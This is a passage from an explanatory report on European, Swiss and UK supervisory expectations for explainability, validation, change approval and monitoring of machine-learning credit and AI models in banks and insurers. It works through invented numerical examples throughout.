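When the link between a model's inputs and outputs is hard to see, the ECB expects banks to use explainability tools to help show that the model meets the "plausible and intuitive" requirement. These tools should show how much each input contributes across all predictions, how the output varies with each input, and which inputs drove any single prediction. The explanations have to be robust, accurate and detailed enough for the reader to act on them, for example by overriding a rating.

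This makes validation depend on the accuracy of the explanation tool. If SHAP ranks income as the most important input and the validators find that sensible, they have checked SHAP's description of the model, which may be wrong. To address this, the ECB requires banks to document the weaknesses of their tools and expects validators to review at least once a year whether the tools are suitable. It also notes that some of these tools are themselves models.

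Some other expectations concern the random choices that training often involves. The bank should store the seeds used to generate the random numbers and, for some methods, the exact order of the loans in the data, so that someone else can rebuild the same model. Validators should check how much the results depend on that randomness.

The ECB also warns against using the same loans to train the ranking model and to estimate each grade's default rate. A machine learning model separates safe loans from risky ones more sharply in its training data than in new data. The estimated default rate is then too low for the safest grade and too high for the riskiest. In the mortgage example, this exaggerated split would lower the capital requirement even though the average default rate was right.

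Like the US agencies in 2011, the ECB treats frequent overrides as a warning about the model. It is also concerned when staff repeatedly justify overrides poorly, and it particularly suspects that the model is too complex. Staff should consult the explainability tools before overriding a rating, and the ECB advises banks to record which tools staff used.

### An invented choice between two models

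In this invented example, a bank has to choose between a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Validators test both models on 20,000 loans from a later year, of which 600 defaulted. They count how many of those 600 each model had placed in the riskiest fifth.

| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
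|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 12 | 60 |
| Defaulters caught, development data | 46% | 63% |
| Defaulters caught, later loans | 270 of 600 (45%) | 294 of 600 (49%) |
| Defaulters that only this model caught | 42 | 66 |

The boosted trees overfit, as the drop from 63% to 49% shows, but they still catch 24 more defaulters than the regression. To see whether this lead could be luck, the validators look at the 108 defaulters that only one model caught, 66 by the trees and 42 by the regression. If the models were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √108 = 10.4. A lead of 24 is 2.3 standard deviations, so it is probably real. But the true lead could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 44. All the loans also come from a single year, and a recession might shrink or reverse the lead.

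The bank makes 100,000 loans a year and loses €4,000 on each default. If it refused the riskiest fifth of applicants, it would avoid about 120 more defaults a year with the boosted trees than with the regression, saving €480,000. Additional validation, monitoring and specialist staff would cost €350,000. On these figures, the complex model saves €130,000 more than it costs, but it loses money if its true advantage is near the bottom of the range.

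The developers then find that much of the boosted trees' gain comes from one interaction, in which high debt is far riskier for people who have recently changed jobs. They add this interaction to the regression, which now catches 285 defaulters. The boosted trees still catch nine more, but that is worth €180,000 a year, about half of what the boosted trees would cost. The bank keeps the improved regression and uses the boosted trees as a challenger model.

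A complex model therefore has to outperform the best simple model the bank could build, which may be better than the one it already has. The bank's finance department might also want to count any capital saved by using the boosted trees as a benefit. A supervisor applying the EBA's test should ignore that saving, because the model's estimates would produce it even if they were wrong.

### When the better estimate is not intuitive

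Suppose one of the 60 inputs records whether an applicant has recently changed phone number. Applicants who have changed number default more often than others with the same income, debts and repayment history, and nobody at the bank can say why. If the bank drops the input because it is unintuitive, its estimates get worse, and a rule meant to ensure adequate capital makes the capital figure less accurate.

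The EBA expects banks to review, rather than immediately discard, any non-financial variable that turns out to be statistically significant. It suggests investigating how the variable affects borrowers' finances and whether a financial variable would predict as well or better. If some people change phone numbers to avoid creditors, for example, data on unpaid utility bills might capture the same risk more directly and would be harder for applicants to manipulate.

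Supervisors also have a good statistical reason to want an explanation. As with back-tests, even a very large set of loans may cover only a few independent years, and a pattern that held in those years can vanish in the next recession. Knowing what causes the pattern adds evidence from outside the data that it will last.

People are good at inventing causes after they see a result. If the data had shown that applicants with new phone numbers were safer, someone would have said that such applicants shop around for cheaper contracts. An explanation deserves more weight if it leads to another prediction the bank can test, for example that the effect will shrink once the model includes unpaid bills.

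At one point the EBA paraphrases the legal standard as "plausible and interpretable", but interpretable doesn't mean the same as intuitive. A logistic regression that assigns more risk to higher incomes is easy to interpret but unintuitive. An unintuitive effect justifies investigating an input, but shouldn't be enough to reject it. If the effect persists through several years, including a downturn, and the bank has found no financial variable to replace the input, a supervisor would do better to accept it with a larger safety margin than to insist on a worse estimate. The regulation already requires margins for estimation error, but its wording still allows the supervisor to refuse the input.

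### Changing an approved model

A supervisor's permission covers only the model it approved, so later changes matter almost as much as the first application. Current rules sort changes into three classes. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would keep the classes but move many changes out of the strictest one. The numerical thresholds refer to risk-weighted exposure, the total from which a bank calculates its minimum capital.

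| What the bank must do | Changes covered by the draft rules |
|---|---|
| Obtain approval first | A switch from a simple linear model to a random forest or neural network; a cut of at least 15% in the risk-weighted exposure that the model covers, or of at least 1.5% in the whole group's |
| Notify the supervisor two months ahead | Most new or reweighted inputs; refitting that goes beyond adding the latest year's data; a cut of at least 5% in the exposure that the model covers |
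| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Routine refitting with the latest year's data; stricter validation tests |

The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March (Ettl, 2026, *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)*). The Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December. Under the existing rules, the ECB already expects banks to seek approval for their first move from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine learning one.

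For changes to a model, only reductions in risk-weighted exposure count towards the thresholds. In the mortgage example, lowering the estimate from 2% to 1.5% cuts the exposure by 16%, which is enough on its own to require approval. Splitting the borrowers into halves at 1% and 3% cuts it by 4%, which is below every threshold. The EBA considered using the thresholds alone, which would have removed the approval requirement for about 70% of the changes that needed it in the previous three years. It kept the requirement for switches between model types because their effects may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle.

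Suppose a model updates itself every month, and each update reduces the risk-weighted exposure by 1.5%. No single update comes near a threshold for the model's own loans, but EU rules forbid banks to split one material change into several smaller ones, so the bank has to add the updates up. The total reduction is 5.9% after four months, enough to require advance notice, and 15.3% after eleven, enough to require approval. The notice period is also a problem, because the model would produce another two updates before the supervisor's two months to object to the first had ended.

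The ECB wants banks to justify using a self-updating model, monitor how its logic changes, and automatically block any update that needs approval or advance notice. Banks must also detect when a series of small updates adds up to a material change. During the consultation on the draft, banks complained that the treatment of routine refitting might deter the use of machine learning. The EBA replied that credit risk does not change often and that parameters should generally be stable. It does allow a challenger model to retrain freely, as long as the model that sets capital stays the same.

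In March 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that from 1 October banks could start using a materially changed credit model soon after submitting a complete application, if their own control staff credibly confirmed that it met the rules. Until inspectors have examined the model on site, its risk weights cannot fall below 98% of the old ones. The bank in the mortgage example would at first have to hold about €306 million, instead of the €261 million that its new model implied. The ECB carried out 74 such inspections in 2025, more than 90% of them because of banks' requests, and wants to spend more time on models that look risky. It can still make a bank wait in sensitive cases, but has not said whether a first machine learning model counts as sensitive.

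The floor protects capital well enough, but it protects borrowers less. The use test requires banks to use the same ratings in lending decisions, so a faulty model can harm borrowers before inspectors examine it.

### Where the AI Act comes in

The use test also links capital models to the AI Act. In 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Act, the EBA argued that the high-risk category should cover credit scoring only when a bank uses it to decide on a loan, and should not apply directly to capital models. The EBA accepted that the Act might still affect capital models substantially, because banks have to use the ratings from these models in lending. The ECB also says in its 2026 guide that the Act could affect capital models through this link.

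In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* gives examples of duties that match quite closely, namely monitoring systems, keeping logs and reporting incidents, all of which banks already do in some form. But Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* says the Act does not relax its requirements for banks on human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even though banking law already regulates these heavily, so a bank that satisfies its capital supervisor may still fall short of the Act.

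The EBA acknowledged in 2023 that the capital rules exist to make banks hold enough capital for their risks and do not address unlawful discrimination. It also argued that separating customers by risk with an accurate, well-governed model would not in itself violate anyone's fundamental rights. But an input like the phone number could predict default accurately and still put recent immigrants at an unlawful disadvantage, because they may change numbers more often than other people.

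## Switzerland: what FINMA looks for in AI applications

Switzerland has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. FINMA, which supervises banks, insurers and fund managers, examines their use of AI under general financial law. In December 2024 it published its findings so far, drawn from discussions with firms and a first round of on-site reviews, in *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (Guidance 08/2024).

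In each of seven areas, FINMA separates what it observed in firms from what it assessed, so readers can see what a supervisor checks on a visit. Unlike the US agencies in 2026, FINMA did not exclude generative AI. It does not regard AI as high-risk in itself, because the risk depends on how complex, adaptive and autonomous an application is and where the firm uses it.

### Legal status

Swiss financial law requires firms to organise themselves properly and control their risks, whatever technology they use. A legal commentary on Mondaq traces these duties to the Banking Act and the Financial Institutions Act, and notes that FINMA's guidance is not a binding circular and creates no new duties. An insurer with no list of its AI applications has therefore not broken any rule in the guidance, but FINMA could treat the missing list as evidence that the insurer is badly organised. Unlike the US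 agencies, FINMA has not promised to refrain from criticising firms merely for departing from its guidance.

In its guidance, FINMA explicitly states one general expectation, that firms consider how AI changes their risks and adjust their governance and controls to match. Most of the rest is written in the past tense, as a report of what FINMA "assessed". A bank that reads that FINMA assessed whether inventories were complete will reasonably conclude that it should have a complete one. FINMA confirmed this reading in its 2025 annual report, which says the guidance contains its "expectations".

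FINMA had already set out expectations on AI and inspected firms against them, according to datenrecht.ch (2024), a Swiss data law site. The law firm VISCHER considered those earlier expectations less binding than formal guidance, and thought firms could take a different approach if they had a sensible plan.

### The seven areas

| Area | What FINMA observed in firms | What FINMA assessed |
|---|---|---|
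| Governance | Firms concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to bias, errors and poor explainability. Separate teams built AI, which made it hard to assign responsibility | Whether firms with many or significant applications had clear responsibilities, testing requirements, documentation standards and broad training |
| Inventory and risk classification | Some firms defined AI narrowly, and many struggled to list every application | Whether the definition was broad enough, the inventory complete and each application classified by risk |
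| Data quality | Some firms had no requirements or controls | Whether internal rules called for complete and correct data with secure access |
| Testing and monitoring | Some firms chose poor performance indicators or tests, or monitored badly | Whether firms tested accuracy, robustness, stability and, if necessary, bias, and watched for changes in the input data |
| Documentation | Some firms had no central requirements, and some records lacked detail or did not suit their readers | For material applications, whether records covered purpose, data, choice of model, assumptions, limitations, tests and fallbacks |
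| Explainability | Firms often could not understand, explain or reproduce results | Where a firm had to justify decisions, whether it understood the application's drivers or its behaviour under different conditions |
| Independent review | Some firms did not clearly separate it from development, and only a few reviewed the whole development process | For material applications, whether reviewers gave an objective, informed opinion and developers took account of it |

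FINMA does not say how many firms it reviewed or how it chose them, so readers cannot tell from its use of "some" and "often" how common each weakness is.

The inventory matters because a firm cannot test an application it doesn't know it has. Employees can open a chatbot without telling anyone, and FINMA found that firms sometimes could not tell whether software they had bought contained AI. FINMA favours a broad definition of AI because traditional methods can carry similar risks. If a bank counts only neural networks as AI, it won't apply its AI checks to a logistic regression that wrongly refuses the same applicants a neural network would.

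A firm ranks the applications in its inventory by materiality and by the probability that something will go wrong. FINMA treats explainability as a factor in that probability, along with autonomy, frequent recalibration and links between models. An opaque tool that sorts internal mail can therefore stay in a low category because little depends on it, but the same opacity in a tool that settles insurance claims is a reason for much closer control.

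In FINMA's view, data quality is often more important than the choice of model. CDBF's *Artificial intelligence*, a Swiss banking law commentary, calls this a demanding expectation for firms that buy their AI, since they often know nothing about the data behind it.

### The 2025 survey

Between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025, FINMA (2025) surveyed about 400 licensed institutions. Around half used AI or were developing their first applications, and another quarter planned to use it within three years. Of the 187 institutions using AI, 100 were banks and securities firms, 75 were insurers and insurance intermediaries, and 12 were other institutions. Most of the 187 (91%) also used generative AI. Respondents had an average of about five applications in use and nine in development, though a tool that drafts emails would count the same as one that prices insurance.

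In the survey, firms gave the highest priority to risks involving data quality, data protection and explainability. In its reviews, however, FINMA had found that firms concentrated on data protection and neglected explainability. FINMA published its guidance midway through the survey, which may have influenced some answers. Firms may also have named explainability as a risk without managing it.

When it released the results, FINMA advised firms to contact it in good time if they planned to use AI in critical processes or to calculate regulatory figures.

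### Drivers, or behaviour under different conditions

FINMA examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. Under this approach, it would give a lot of attention to a tool that refuses mortgages and little to one that suggests presentation titles, however opaque the latter was.

In these cases FINMA looked for an understanding of "the drivers of the applications or the behaviour under different conditions". The drivers are the factors that account for the model's results, such as an applicant's income or debts. To identify them, someone has to inspect the model or rely on feature attribution. Behaviour under different conditions is what the model does when its inputs or circumstances change. The bank can test this by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, without inspecting the model itself.

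Like behavioural experiments, SHAP and LIME feed altered cases to the model, but they then estimate how much each input contributed to the prediction, using assumptions that may be wrong. A behavioural experiment only records how the model responds. If a bank halves an applicant's stated income and the predicted chance of default rises from 2% to 5%, the bank knows that the model responds that way, even if it doesn't know why.

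Here are invented results for a model that scores loans to small businesses. The bank takes one application and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the application | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Turnover 10% lower | 2.3% |
| Turnover 20% lower | 2.9% |
| Turnover 30% lower | 2.4% |
| Tax return missing | 1.1% |

The model has two faults. It predicts less risk for a business that has lost 30% of its turnover than for one that has lost 20%. It also nearly halves the predicted risk when the tax return is missing, perhaps because loan officers used to waive the return only for customers they trusted. Applicants could learn to leave the return out. A list of the model's main drivers, with turnover at the top, would have looked sensible without revealing either fault.

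Experiments have limits too, because a bank can't test every combination of inputs. With 30 inputs and five possible values for each, there are 5³⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁰, and testing them all at a million a second would take roughly 30 million years. The bank has to test a sample instead. If it draws 3,000 applications at random and finds no implausible answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of such answers is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For a bank that scores 100,000 applications a year, that still allows for up to 100 implausible answers a year. The 0.1% figure also applies only to applicants like those in the sample.

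Knowing the drivers would help the bank decide what to test. If the model relies heavily on turnover, testers can try many more values of it. A careful firm will therefore want both kinds of evidence, although FINMA's wording accepts either. If a firm can manage only one, evidence of behaviour is more useful to a supervisor, who can ask the firm to repeat the experiment and compare the results.

FINMA does not rule out opaque applications, but the less a firm understands a system or the data behind it, the more important FINMA considers it to check that the system serves its purpose. It wants these checks done before use, after changes and continuously. Its suggested tests include cases with a known right answer, borderline and extreme cases, deliberately faulty inputs and comparison with a simpler model. FINMA also assessed whether experts in the relevant field had supplied test questions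 and expected answers in advance, which guards against explanations invented afterwards.

### Results that do not repeat

FINMA includes repeatability among the things a firm can test. Reproducing a result should be easier than explaining it, since the firm only has to run the same case again. A conventional credit model will normally return the same score if the bank has kept the model and the data. But a language model may generate its words partly at random, so the same insurance claim can get a different recommendation the second time.

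Poor repeatability also makes behavioural experiments more expensive. Imagine that an insurer asks a language model 20 times whether to pay a claim, and it recommends payment 14 times. The insurer changes only the claimant's nationality, asks another 20 times and gets 12 recommendations to pay. The rate has fallen from 70% to 60%, but the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.15

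or 15 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gap of ten. The insurer would need about 180 runs of each version before a gap of that size amounted to two standard errors. With a model that always gives the same answer, one run of each would show whether nationality had affected this claim.

### Overrides as evidence

According to FINMA, monitoring includes analysing cases in which users ignored or changed an application's output, because their corrections can point to weaknesses. US and euro-area supervisors treat overrides of credit ratings in much the same way. FINMA extends the idea to all AI applications and to output that staff ignore. If an employee deletes a chatbot's draft and writes a new one, the firm has no evidence of the failure unless it keeps a log.

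Where overrides occur is more informative than how many there are overall. Suppose an insurer's model proposes payments on 1,000 claims and staff change only 40 of them, or 4%. If 24 of those changes fall among 120 claims for water damage, staff are changing 20% of the water damage claims and under 2% of the rest. The insurer then knows where to look for a fault, even if nobody understands the model. It still has to find out whether the changes were right, for example by asking another claims expert to assess the water damage cases without seeing the model's figures or the staff's.

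A low rate of overrides is harder to interpret, because staff may be accepting whatever the model proposes. The insurer could test this by planting 50 claims with wrong proposals. If staff correct 45 of them, the low rate is good evidence that the model's proposals are usually right. If they correct only 10, they are catching one error in five, so an override rate of 4% could mean about 20% of proposals are wrong.

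Some errors never reach a person who could correct them. For example, if a system for detecting money laundering fails to flag a transfer, no employee is prompted to review it. The bank has to check a sample of unflagged transfers to find such failures.

### How much explanation is enough

FINMA does not define explainability, name any explanation tool or set a standard that explanations must meet. A bank might test how its model responds to ten of its 60 inputs and not know whether that would satisfy FINMA. FINMA also lists clients, auditors and employees together, without distinguishing what each needs to know. If a firm can establish neither what drives an application's results nor how the application behaves, FINMA doesn't say whether the firm must add controls, restrict the application or stop using it.

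Firms also set their own criteria for classifying risk. FINMA's checks on documentation and independent review apply to material applications, so a firm that rates an application's risk too low may avoid them. The main protection against this is FINMA's check on the classification.

Commentators read FINMA's guidance differently. The Mondaq article combines it with data protection and other law, and concludes that a fintech firm must be able to explain each result in words a layperson can follow. That is stricter than FINMA's own wording, under which evidence about an application's behaviour can be enough. The article also says FINMA expects a named individual, not just a committee, to be accountable for each material application, but FINMA wrote only of clear responsibilities. CDBF is more cautious and finds many questions about implementation still open.

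A reasonable argument for leaving the standard open is that one written for credit scores would suit chatbots badly. But with an open standard, two inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same model, and the bank would have no text to cite in contesting either one. FINMA said in 2024 that it would refine its expectations with experience and publish them where necessary.

### Agents and new legislation

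FINMA's more recent statements concern access and dependence on outside providers more than explanation. In its survey of risks, FINMA (2025) called for more robust controls when firms outsource critical functions. Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that in the next edition, in December 2026, FINMA warns about AI agents that can reach sensitive data and carry out tasks in a firm's systems. FINMA has also seen frontier models find weaknesses in financial firms' software much faster than before, which leaves the firms with far more to repair. According to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026), FINMA is now examining how firms oversee autonomous AI, what information it can reach and when a person should review its actions. A firm can determine what information an agent can reach from its system permissions,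 even if it cannot explain anything the agent does.

In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law where necessary (Federal Council, *AI regulation*, 2025). The federal communications office now expects to consult on a draft act in spring 2027 (OFCOM, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, but the government wants most changes to be sector-specific. Swiss data protection law already requires firms to tell people about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and in principle lets them ask for a human review.

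## United Kingdom: the PRA's model risk principles and what it found in banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), like FINMA, treats an AI model that is hard to explain as riskier. The PRA published its principles on model risk (SS1/23) in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. Under the principles, each bank rates its models, taking into account how hard they are to explain, and uses the ratings to decide how closely to check them. By October 2025 the PRA had found AI models with lower ratings than the banks' own policies allowed.

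### The five principles and the banks they cover

Under SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects the following:

1. The bank defines what counts as a model, lists all its models and sorts them into tiers by risk.
2. The board decides how much model risk to accept, and a named senior manager answers for the whole system.
3. Developers choose suitable methods and data, test each model under varied conditions and document it.
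4. Independent validators review each model and return to it periodically.
5. If a model performs badly, the bank adjusts its output or restricts its use.

Under the second principle, directors of British banks should understand the limits of their bank's most material models and challenge the results. The accountable manager will most likely be the chief risk officer. The 2026 US guidance, by contrast, gives boards no specific duties.

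The principles in SS1/23 apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models for at least one part of their capital requirement. These firms should apply them to all their models, including those in foreign branches and subsidiaries. The draft covered every bank, but the PRA narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled which banks would qualify for simpler rules, according to *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft. A lender that scores every applicant with machine learning but calculates its capital with standard risk weights is therefore outside SS1/23, though it must still manage the risk from its models as it would any other risk.

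The PRA also defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. Its definition includes methods with qualitative output, because the PRA wanted to cover AI that recommends products to customers as well as software that produces a number. The US agencies left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, but British banks often class it as high risk under SS1/23, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June. The consortium is a discussion group of firms and outside experts, whose views are not official policy.

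### How opacity raises a rating

A model's tier depends on both its materiality and its complexity. Complexity covers the data, the method, the model's place in the bank's computer systems and how heavily staff use it. For advanced techniques, the Prudential Regulation Authority says a bank "may also" consider unstructured data, possible bias, and measures of interpretability and explainability.

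Seven respondents had called the draft list of factors too prescriptive. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let each bank choose the relevant ones, provided that it measured complexity in some way, since more complex models tend to be more uncertain. By October 2025 the PRA was calling explainability and interpretability "key factors" in a model's complexity, which is firmer than the "may" in the 2023 text. A bank that leaves them out can still cite that text, but the PRA would probably challenge it.

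Suppose a bank scores three candidate models for personal loans from 1 to 3 on each of three factors. A total of 3 or 4 means low complexity, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 or more high. The figures and intervals are invented.

| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Boosted trees that also use payment descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Method | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of explanation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
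| Complexity | 3 (low) | 6 (medium) | 8 (high) |
| Monitoring | Every six months | Every three months | Every month |
| Revalidation | Every three years | Every two years | Every year |

All three models would decide on the same loans, so their materiality is the same. The boosted trees in the middle column are rated medium complexity only because they are hard to explain. If they scored 1 on that factor, their total would be 4, and the bank would monitor them half as often.

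The PRA lets banks decide how often to monitor and revalidate a model, but expects them to base that frequency, and the depth of validators' reviews, on the model's tier. Respondents asked for a minimum validation frequency for the lowest tier, but the PRA refused because no single minimum would suit every firm and type of model.

### Asking for explanations where they are scarce

Under this system, a bank has to work hardest to explain the models it is least able to explain. The less explainable a model is, the more intensively validators should review it, including whether its theory and choice of inputs make sense. Its documentation should also let an outside expert understand how it operates. These demands are easy to meet for a logistic regression, which gets the lighter review.

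A supervisor could answer that a higher tier means more checking, and that validators can run sensitivity tests, challenger models and back-tests without an explanation of the model. This answer is good for monitoring but weaker for reviewing conceptual soundness, where validators have to say why the model should work on cases they have not yet seen.

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one for smaller and UK-focused large banks, one for global banks and one for insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants thought validation based on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. This would suit the model tiers well, because opacity is a sensible reason for a high rating if the rating leads to harder tests. A bank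 that responds to a high rating only by producing more feature-attribution charts spends more and learns little.

The rating also gives developers an incentive to understate how hard a model is to explain. In the example, they could run SHAP on the boosted trees, get a clear ranking of inputs and argue that the model deserves a 1 for difficulty of explanation. If the ranking were wrong, the bank would relax its checks on a model it had misunderstood.

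### What the PRA told chief risk officers

The PRA presented its concerns to 21 firms at two sessions on 20 and 22 October 2025 (PRA, 2025). Its slides draw on a review of how banks govern AI and machine learning, but they don't include the number of banks that had each weakness.

Some banks had not followed their own rating rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the example of a policy that requires AI models to be rated at least medium complexity, while the inventory lists such models as low. Under SS1/23, the model's owner is responsible for the tier and validators should reassess it independently, so there are two chances to catch the error. Anyone with access to the inventory can also find it easily by filtering for machine learning models rated low. The error matters because the models get less scrutiny and the total model risk reported to the board is too low.

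Rating each model alone can understate a bank's total model risk, even if every rating is correct. The PRA warned that a technique may look unimportant in one portfolio but matter a great deal when a bank reuses it across many portfolios or countries. Suppose a bank has ten loan portfolios, each with a model whose estimate of yearly losses is typically off by £1 million. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the total is typically off by √10 × £1 million, or about £3.2 million. If all ten models share one flaw, such as treating missing income as average income, the errors add up to £10 million. Real portfolios would usually fall somewhere in between, but the bank could not tell where from ten separate low ratings.

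The PRA also criticised testing on clean data when the model will work with messier data. Suppose a model classifies 95% of clean applications correctly, but only 70% of those with missing or badly formatted entries. If a fifth of live applications have such entries, its accuracy in use is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so it makes twice as many errors as the test suggested. Some applicants may also falsify entries, which a random sample of old applications may not reveal.

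Holding back part of the data for testing does not solve this. If a bank builds a model on branch customers and tests it on other branch customers, the test cannot show how well the model will work for people who apply online. The PRA added that standard tests often assume independent cases and stable conditions, which may not hold for the data. Like the EBA, it reminded banks that a simpler technique may be preferable when machine learning predicts only slightly better.

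The PRA told the banks that using tools such as SHAP and LIME to explain an AI model is "likely to mislead" them about which inputs matter, and therefore about how the model behaves. It based this warning on an experiment by Bank of England staff. This leaves banks in an awkward position, because the PRA also wants explainability to count in the ratings, and banks commonly use these tools to demonstrate it.

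### Monitoring that comes too late

Banks told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that how often they monitored a model depended on its tier, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. The PRA concluded that banks were not monitoring AI models often enough, and that six months between checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself.

Like the European capital model that updated itself every month, such a model can drift a long way in small steps. Suppose its predicted default rate falls each week by 1% of the previous week's figure, and the bank tolerates a drift of 10%. The model passes that limit in week 11, but a bank that checks every six months finds out 15 weeks later, when the prediction has fallen by nearly a quarter. SS1/23 already expects banks to test models when small changes add up to a material one, and the PRA suggested keeping a running total of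 these changes.

It also proposed clear, measurable triggers for revalidation, linked to the amount of model risk the board has accepted. A trigger might be a set rise in missed first payments, a shift in the mix of applicants or a jump in the number of decisions staff override. Weekly checks need these signals because defaults take too long to appear.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a bank orders a revalidation whenever missed payments exceed the forecast by two standard deviations. If the results follow a normal distribution, chance alone would cause that in about 2.3% of checks. With two checks a year, the bank gets a false alarm roughly once in 22 years. With weekly checks, it gets more than one a year, and staff may learn to ignore them. Raising the limit to three standard deviations cuts false alarms from weekly checks to about one in 14 years, but the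 bank will take longer to notice small faults. It could use the lower limit to prompt a quick look and the higher one to require a full revalidation.

A well-tested model can still fail after a change in the economy or in the bank's customers, and SS1/23 tells banks to watch for such changes. The slides therefore oversimplify when they attribute declining performance to poor testing during development.

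### Fallback models and shutdown

An AI model can deteriorate faster than anyone can repair it. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore suggested that banks approve a fallback model in advance or keep a challenger model ready. A bank that has replaced a logistic regression with boosted trees could keep the old model as the fallback. The bank would need to keep validating the old model and check that the two don't depend on the same data, because switching wouldn't help if both used the same wrong income figures from a supplier.

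The PRA mentioned kill switches for extreme cases. Trading firms already use them to stop algorithms. According to the February edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members worry that shutting down a faulty system could also block payments across the financial system. A lender could more safely turn off a credit-scoring model if loan officers could handle the applications or a fallback was ready. Without either, the bank would have to stop lending or keep using a model it knew to be faulty.

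### Stress-test models come under the same principles

In April 2026 the PRA extended SS1/23 to the stress-test models of banks that have permission to use their own capital models. Stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in conditions such as a severe recession. An older statement, SS3/18, used to cover these banks' stress-test models and still applies to banks without that permission. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article for the accounting firm Grant Thornton, describes the change as a real tightening of the rules, although it looked administrative. Banks covered by the change must now put their stress-test models in the main inventory, rate them in the same way as capital models and name a senior manager responsible for them. If a bank uses machine learning to group borrowers within such a model, the explainability provisions apply to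 that part too.

Explanation matters more for stress-test models than for most lending models, because no back-test can cover a recession that has not happened. Validators have to rely much more on whether the model's logic makes sense. It is therefore easier to defend counting opacity in the rating of a stress-test model than in the rating of a loan score with years of results.

### Does AI need rules of its own?

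Most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables did not yet see a need for detailed rules or guidance on AI. Several called SS1/23 pragmatic, and the Bank reported broad support for principles that leave firms room to innovate. But some asked the authorities to share examples of good and bad practice.

In January 2026 ministers asked the Bank and the PRA for a plan to enable safe AI innovation. Deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) replied on 1 April that they intended to build on SS1/23 during the year, using what supervisors had learned about good practice, but did not say what form this would take. They also said they were keeping under review whether technology-neutral rules would remain enough.

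Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January that regulators were not doing enough, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee accused them of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this and pointed to its simulations of how AI could affect the financial system. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* also cites the industry's approval, referring to the Bank's own roundtables. That approval is weak evidence, because firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new duties, but it does show that SS1/23 isn't preventing them from using AI.

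The October findings support each side in part. When a bank ignores its own rating policy, the existing rule is suitable, but a supervisor needs to check the inventory. Slow monitoring is a gap in the rules themselves, because the PRA chose in 2023 not to set a minimum frequency. The PRA could address this without a separate AI rulebook by adding a narrow expectation that banks check self-updating models often enough to catch breaches of the banks' own limits.

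At the AI Consortium's June meeting, one group presented a definition of explainability for generative AI based on understanding how a system makes decisions and whether it behaves as intended. The Bank of England lists human review, adversarial testing and records that auditors can follow among the ways to achieve this. The group also wanted banks to assess the whole system, because a supplier can update one part without the others. These controls are useful, but passing every test shows only that a chatbot behaves well in those tests, and doesn't explain how it makes decisions. Using "explainability" for both would make it harder for a supervisor to know whether a bank can explain its system or has only tested it.

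The group also suggested letting safeguards offset the high ratings that generative AI tends to receive. A bank could then apply lighter controls to a chatbot that only drafts internal notes. But under SS1/23, these ratings determine how closely a model is checked, and safeguards need checking too. One member questioned whether complexity alone should drive the rating, since banks have long experience with complex models and the new difficulty is unpredictable output. A bank could measure that unpredictability by running the same request many times. The consortium planned to publish its final report before the end of 2026.

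In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice of the kind some firms had requested. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published the same month, surveyed 196 firms. Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The respondents include insurers and investment firms outside SS1/23, so the figures do not show that half of the banks it covers are falling short. They do suggest that supervisors could expose gaps by asking to see firms' monitoring results, and that asking for another AI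 policy would change little.

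## Do the standard explanation tools rank the right inputs? A test by Bank of England staff

Validators who cannot understand a model by inspecting it often judge it from a list of its most important inputs, which works only if the list is accurate.

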